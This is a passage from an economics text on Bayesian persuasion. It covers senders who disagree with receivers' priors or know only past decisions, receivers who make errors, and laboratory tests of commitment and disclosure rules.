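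Alonso and Câmara show that, for almost every pair of priors, some study benefits the sender if there are at least three states, the receiver's action equals her expectation of the state, and the sender's payoff varies smoothly with that action. The theorem doesn't cover accept-or-reject decisions, but disagreement can still change the best disclosure rule for them, and that rule may no longer be a cutoff.

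Suppose the test has five equally likely results (20, 30, 40, 50 and 60) and the receiver requires an average of 50. She agrees about the quality each result implies, but believes that only 5 percent of candidates are at 30 and that 35 percent are at 40. The sender gains 20 acceptances per 100 candidates from passing either group, but by the receiver's beliefs, passing everyone at 30 lowers the average less than passing everyone at 40. The sender therefore passes everyone at 60, 50 and 30, and a random 29 percent of those at 40. By his count she accepts 66 percent of candidates, against 51 percent under the best cutoff. The exchange argument fails because he counts acceptances with his own probabilities, while the slack in her requirement depends on hers.

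### A sender who knows only past decisions

A sender may not know the prior. In *Data-Driven Persuasion*, Rosenthal (2025) describes a new prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40 percent of defendants, while the judge knows the true share who are guilty.

A 40 percent conviction rate narrows down the share of defendants who are guilty. If earlier prosecutors sought as many convictions as possible, half of the convicted and none of the acquitted were guilty, so 20 percent of all defendants were guilty. If they sought as few as possible, all of the convicted and half of the acquitted were guilty, so 70 percent of all defendants were guilty. Any share in between also fits.

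The newcomer's safest choice is to design the investigation for the lowest possible share of guilty defendants. This investigation labels every guilty defendant "guilty" along with a quarter of the innocent, and it guarantees a conviction rate of at least 40 percent.

| True share of guilty defendants | Convictions, investigation designed for 20% | Convictions, investigation designed for 30% | Convictions, if the prosecutor knew the share |
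|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| 30% | 47.5% | 60% | 60% |
| 40% | 55% | 66% | 80% |
| 70% | 77.5% | 83% | 100% |

The safe choice wins more convictions than the court's record if the true share is above 20 percent, but fewer than a better-informed prosecutor would. Designing for 30 percent looks better in every row except the first, where the judge thinks guilt is only 37 percent likely after hearing "guilty" and acquits everyone.

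This method depends on there being only two states. With two actions and three or more states, Rosenthal proves that no signal is guaranteed to match the success rate in the data. A small example with test scores shows why. Suppose a school knows that an employer who requires 50 has been accepting 40 percent of candidates, and that scores imply an expected quality of 60, 40 or 20. Two populations that fit are:

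- 20 candidates at 60 and 80 at 40
- 20 candidates at 60, 20 at 40 and 60 at 20

In both populations, the best rule leads to exactly 40 acceptances. It passes a quarter of the candidates who score 40 in the first population and all of them in the second. If the school used the second population's best rule on the first, everyone would pass, and the employer would reject the whole group because its average score is 44. A rule that leads to 40 acceptances in the first population can lead to at most 30 in the second.

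The school needs more data, but not the full distribution. Rosenthal shows that it is enough to know the frequency of each state in which the receiver would rather reject. Here, that means counting the candidates at 40 and at 20.

### A receiver who makes mistakes

Even a receiver whose threshold and prior are exactly as the sender believes may not act on them reliably. Feng, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Less Rational, More Transparent*, study platforms that award badges to products or trips, and they assume that users follow the logit quantal response model. In this model people choose the better option more often as its advantage grows. With expected quality m and threshold r, the probability of acceptance is

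1 / [1 + exp(−β(m − r))]

The parameter β measures how sharply the user responds. At β = 0 she accepts or rejects with equal probability, and as β grows her behavior approaches that of a rational user. When she is indifferent she accepts half the time, so a badge that only just persuades a rational user is accepted only half as often.

This probability is an S-shaped function of m. The sender therefore faces the same problem as one who knows that thresholds follow a logistic distribution around r, and upper censorship is optimal again. Feng and colleagues prove that the sender should give a less rational user more information by raising the cutoff, which pools fewer scores. The next table applies their model to the running example, with β measured per point of quality.

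| β | Chance she accepts a group averaging 66 | Best cutoff (expected quality) | Accepted at the best cutoff | Accepted at a cutoff of 59 | Accepted at a cutoff of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 59.0 | 56% | 56% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 60.4 | 45% | 28% | 44% |
| 1 | 73% | 61.3 | 35% | 28% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 57% | 61.6 | 31% | 30% | 31% |

A sender who ignores the receiver's errors loses the most acceptances when those errors are rare. At β = 3, raising the cutoff enough to add one point to the passing group's average quality would make her almost certain to accept, and would shrink the group only slightly. A sender who keeps the old cutoff loses 17 acceptances per 100 candidates. At β = 0.3, she responds so weakly to quality that the cutoff hardly matters.

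The sender may not know β. Feng and colleagues look for the rule that guarantees him the largest fraction of what he could have won had he known it. The cutoff designed for a rational receiver can secure as little as 50 percent, while the best robust rule, also a censorship rule, guarantees at least 89.96 percent. A single case with two states reaches both limits. In the running example, a cutoff of 60 roughly matches this guarantee, since it wins 50 of a possible 56 acceptances from a receiver who makes no errors and loses less in the other rows.

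The proof has to address hedging, because a sender who mixes two cutoffs no longer has a censorship rule. Feng and colleagues describe each rule by the share of candidates it pools and show that the sender's payoff has a single peak in that share, even when β is random. One cutoff can therefore do as well as any mixture.

The extra information never harms the user compared with the rule for rational users. But more information is not always better for her. Feng and colleagues construct a case in which a user who makes errors prefers the less informative of two signals, which a rational user would never do.

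### Do receivers accept when only just persuaded?

Experiments can test the assumption that an indifferent receiver says yes. Nguyen (2017), in *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory*, gave each sender two red cards and three blue ones. The sender put each card in its own red or blue envelope, and a computer picked one envelope at random. The receiver saw how the sender had filled the envelopes and the colour of the one selected, then guessed the colour of the card inside. The receiver earned money for a correct guess, and the sender earned money if the receiver guessed red.

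In theory, the sender should put both red cards and two blue ones in red envelopes. A red envelope then holds a red card half the time, and a receiver who breaks ties in his favour guesses red in 80 percent of rounds. If he puts only one blue card in a red envelope, the chance of a red card rises to two-thirds, and she guesses red in 60 percent of rounds with no tie to break. Using two blue cards is better for him only if she guesses red in more than three-quarters of ties.

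Lu's (2017) *Discussion of "Bayesian Persuasion"*, prepared for the workshop where Nguyen presented the results, gives a figure of about 60 percent for ties. The riskier choice therefore wins about 48 percent of rounds, and a sender does better with a safety margin. The sender needs a large margin here because he has only five cards. With finely graded scores, a much smaller one would do.

Apart from ties, the theory correctly predicted what Nguyen's receivers did in 91 percent of rounds. Senders' choices looked random in a pilot with six possible arrangements and 16 paid rounds. Nguyen then reduced the options to four, ran 80 paid rounds with 84 subjects and showed senders the average payoff of each arrangement so far. The share of senders choosing the best arrangement, given how receivers actually behaved, rose from about a third to about 70 percent by the end.

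Lu notes that about half of the senders settled on the best arrangement, a quarter on another, and a quarter never settled. Lu's main doubt is about the feedback, because a sender who tried the best arrangement early and was unlucky would see a low average for it and might abandon it. Some receivers may also have guessed blue to punish senders who told them little, and Lu suggests replacing receivers with a computer to see whether senders change their behaviour.

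### Varying the sender's commitment

Fréchette and colleagues ran the most thorough test, published in *Econometrica* in 2022. An urn holds one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for guessing the colour of the ball drawn, and the sender earns $2 if the receiver guesses red. The receiver's prior probability of red is 1/3 and her threshold for guessing red is 1/2, so the sender's best rule is to report "red" always when the ball is red and half the time when it is blue.

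The sender first chooses a rule, which the receiver sees. After learning the colour of the ball, he can secretly revise the rule. The receiver's message comes from the original rule with probability 20, 80 or 100 percent, depending on the treatment, and she knows this probability. The sender can send any message in half of the treatments, but can only tell the truth or send an empty message in the other half. Across the six treatments, 384 New York University students each played 25 paid rounds in a fixed role with changing partners.

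When senders can lie, the theory predicts a sharp effect of commitment. If the original rule binds only 20 percent of the time, most "red" messages come from revised rules that say "red" whatever the ball, so the receiver ignores them. Persuasion becomes possible once the original rule binds at least half the time. At 80 percent, the sender can do as well as with full commitment by choosing a more honest original rule. That rule reports "red" for only 3/8 of the blue balls, and a sender who can revise always reports "red", so the overall share of blue balls reported as "red" is 0.8 × 3/8 + 0.2, or one half.

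Fréchette and colleagues measure how much information senders give by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would make. The correlation is 0 if she learns nothing useful and 1 if she learns the colour.

| Chance that the original rule binds | 20% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders can lie: predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Senders can lie: observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
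| Senders can't lie: predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Senders can't lie: observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

As predicted, commitment made senders who could lie more informative and those who could not less informative. When senders who could lie had a chance to revise their announced rule, they dropped nearly all of the information they had promised. Receivers allowed for this, responding strongly to the rule when it was certain to bind and hardly at all when it had a 20 percent chance of binding.

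The changes between 20 and 100 percent commitment were smaller than predicted. With full commitment, the ban on lying should in theory make no difference, because the sender can use the empty message for all the red balls and half of the blue ones. But in the experiment, senders who couldn't lie gave far more information than those who could.

### How close senders come to the best rule

In the treatment with 80 percent commitment and no ban on lying, Fréchette and colleagues sorted senders' strategies into four groups. The largest, with 46 percent, was close to the theory. Another 30 percent said "red" whatever the ball's color, in both the original rule and the revision. Fréchette and colleagues call this commitment blindness, meaning that these senders treat a binding promise as cheap talk. A further 9 percent seemed reluctant to lie, and the rest looked like noise. With full commitment,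 only about a quarter of strategies were close to the best rule, and 35 percent conveyed almost no information.

Commitment blindness can explain the gap between the two halves of the experiment. Without commitment, a sender conveys nothing if he can lie and everything if he can't. The bias therefore lowers information in the half where senders can lie and raises it in the half where they can't. A statistical model that combines these types with random errors reproduces 70 to 80 percent of the gap.

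Vadovic considered other explanations in a 2017 discussion of an early version of the paper. Honest senders would report blue balls truthfully more often than senders did in the data. Senders who expect naive receivers would say "red" for nearly every blue ball, which the data didn't show either. Neglect of the prior would not explain behaviour when lying is impossible. Fréchette and colleagues later added that a dislike of lying would make senders too informative when they are free to lie, but the opposite happened in the experiment. They say they can't tell whether blind senders misunderstand commitment, misjudge receivers or simply copy their later choice into the earlier stage.

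Receivers also made mistakes. The *Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) describes an extra treatment with full commitment and only two messages. Receivers guessed red 57 percent of the time when the evidence made red at least as likely as blue, and 11 percent of the time when it didn't. Their guesses also depended on the wording of the message, although only the probability should matter. When red was the better guess, they chose it 62 percent of the time after the message "red" and 38 percent after the message "blue".

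Almost nine in ten individuals nevertheless followed a personal threshold in more than 80 percent of their guesses. Some required far more evidence than a rational receiver would and others far less, and only a quarter had thresholds within 5 percentage points of the rational one. A sender facing such a group is in much the same position as one facing many receivers with different standards, so he should build in a margin.

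Fréchette and colleagues estimated what each rule would have earned against receivers who behaved like theirs. Full disclosure earned more than no information, and partial disclosure earned more than either, as the theory predicts. But the best partial rule revealed more than the theoretical one, reporting about 63 percent of blue balls as blue instead of half. A ball reported as red therefore had a 57 percent chance of being red.

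Another treatment raised the receiver's threshold from 1/2 to 3/4 by paying her $2 for a correct "blue" guess and only 67 cents for a correct "red" one. Senders gave more information, as the model predicts. About 40 percent came close to the best rule, but about a quarter chose a rule suited to a threshold of 1/2, which could not persuade a rational receiver whose threshold was 3/4. These senders made the mistake described at the start of this section, although they had been told the payoffs.

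### Other evidence

People behave more as the theory predicts when the task is simpler. Fréchette and colleagues describe an experiment by Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov that built some of the optimal behaviour into the task. Senders came close to the best rule on average and gained more by designing information than by offering money. In *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021), single senders used noisy signals and receivers followed their suggestions, which Wu and Ye consider strong support for Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory. Two senders who competed in sequence revealed more in total than one did.

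There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. Mensch (2026), in *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion*, cites two studies, one of quality scores for health insurance plans and one of coarse ratings, that assume a particular form for the sender's problem and estimate its parameters. Mensch proposes a test that needs no assumption about what the sender wants. The analyst needs to know the decision-maker's prior and payoffs, and how often she makes each choice in each state. A sender who chooses to persuade must do worse when a report leaves the decision-maker's belief at her prior. If the observed choices could have come from reports that sometimes left her belief there, no such sender can have designed the information she received.
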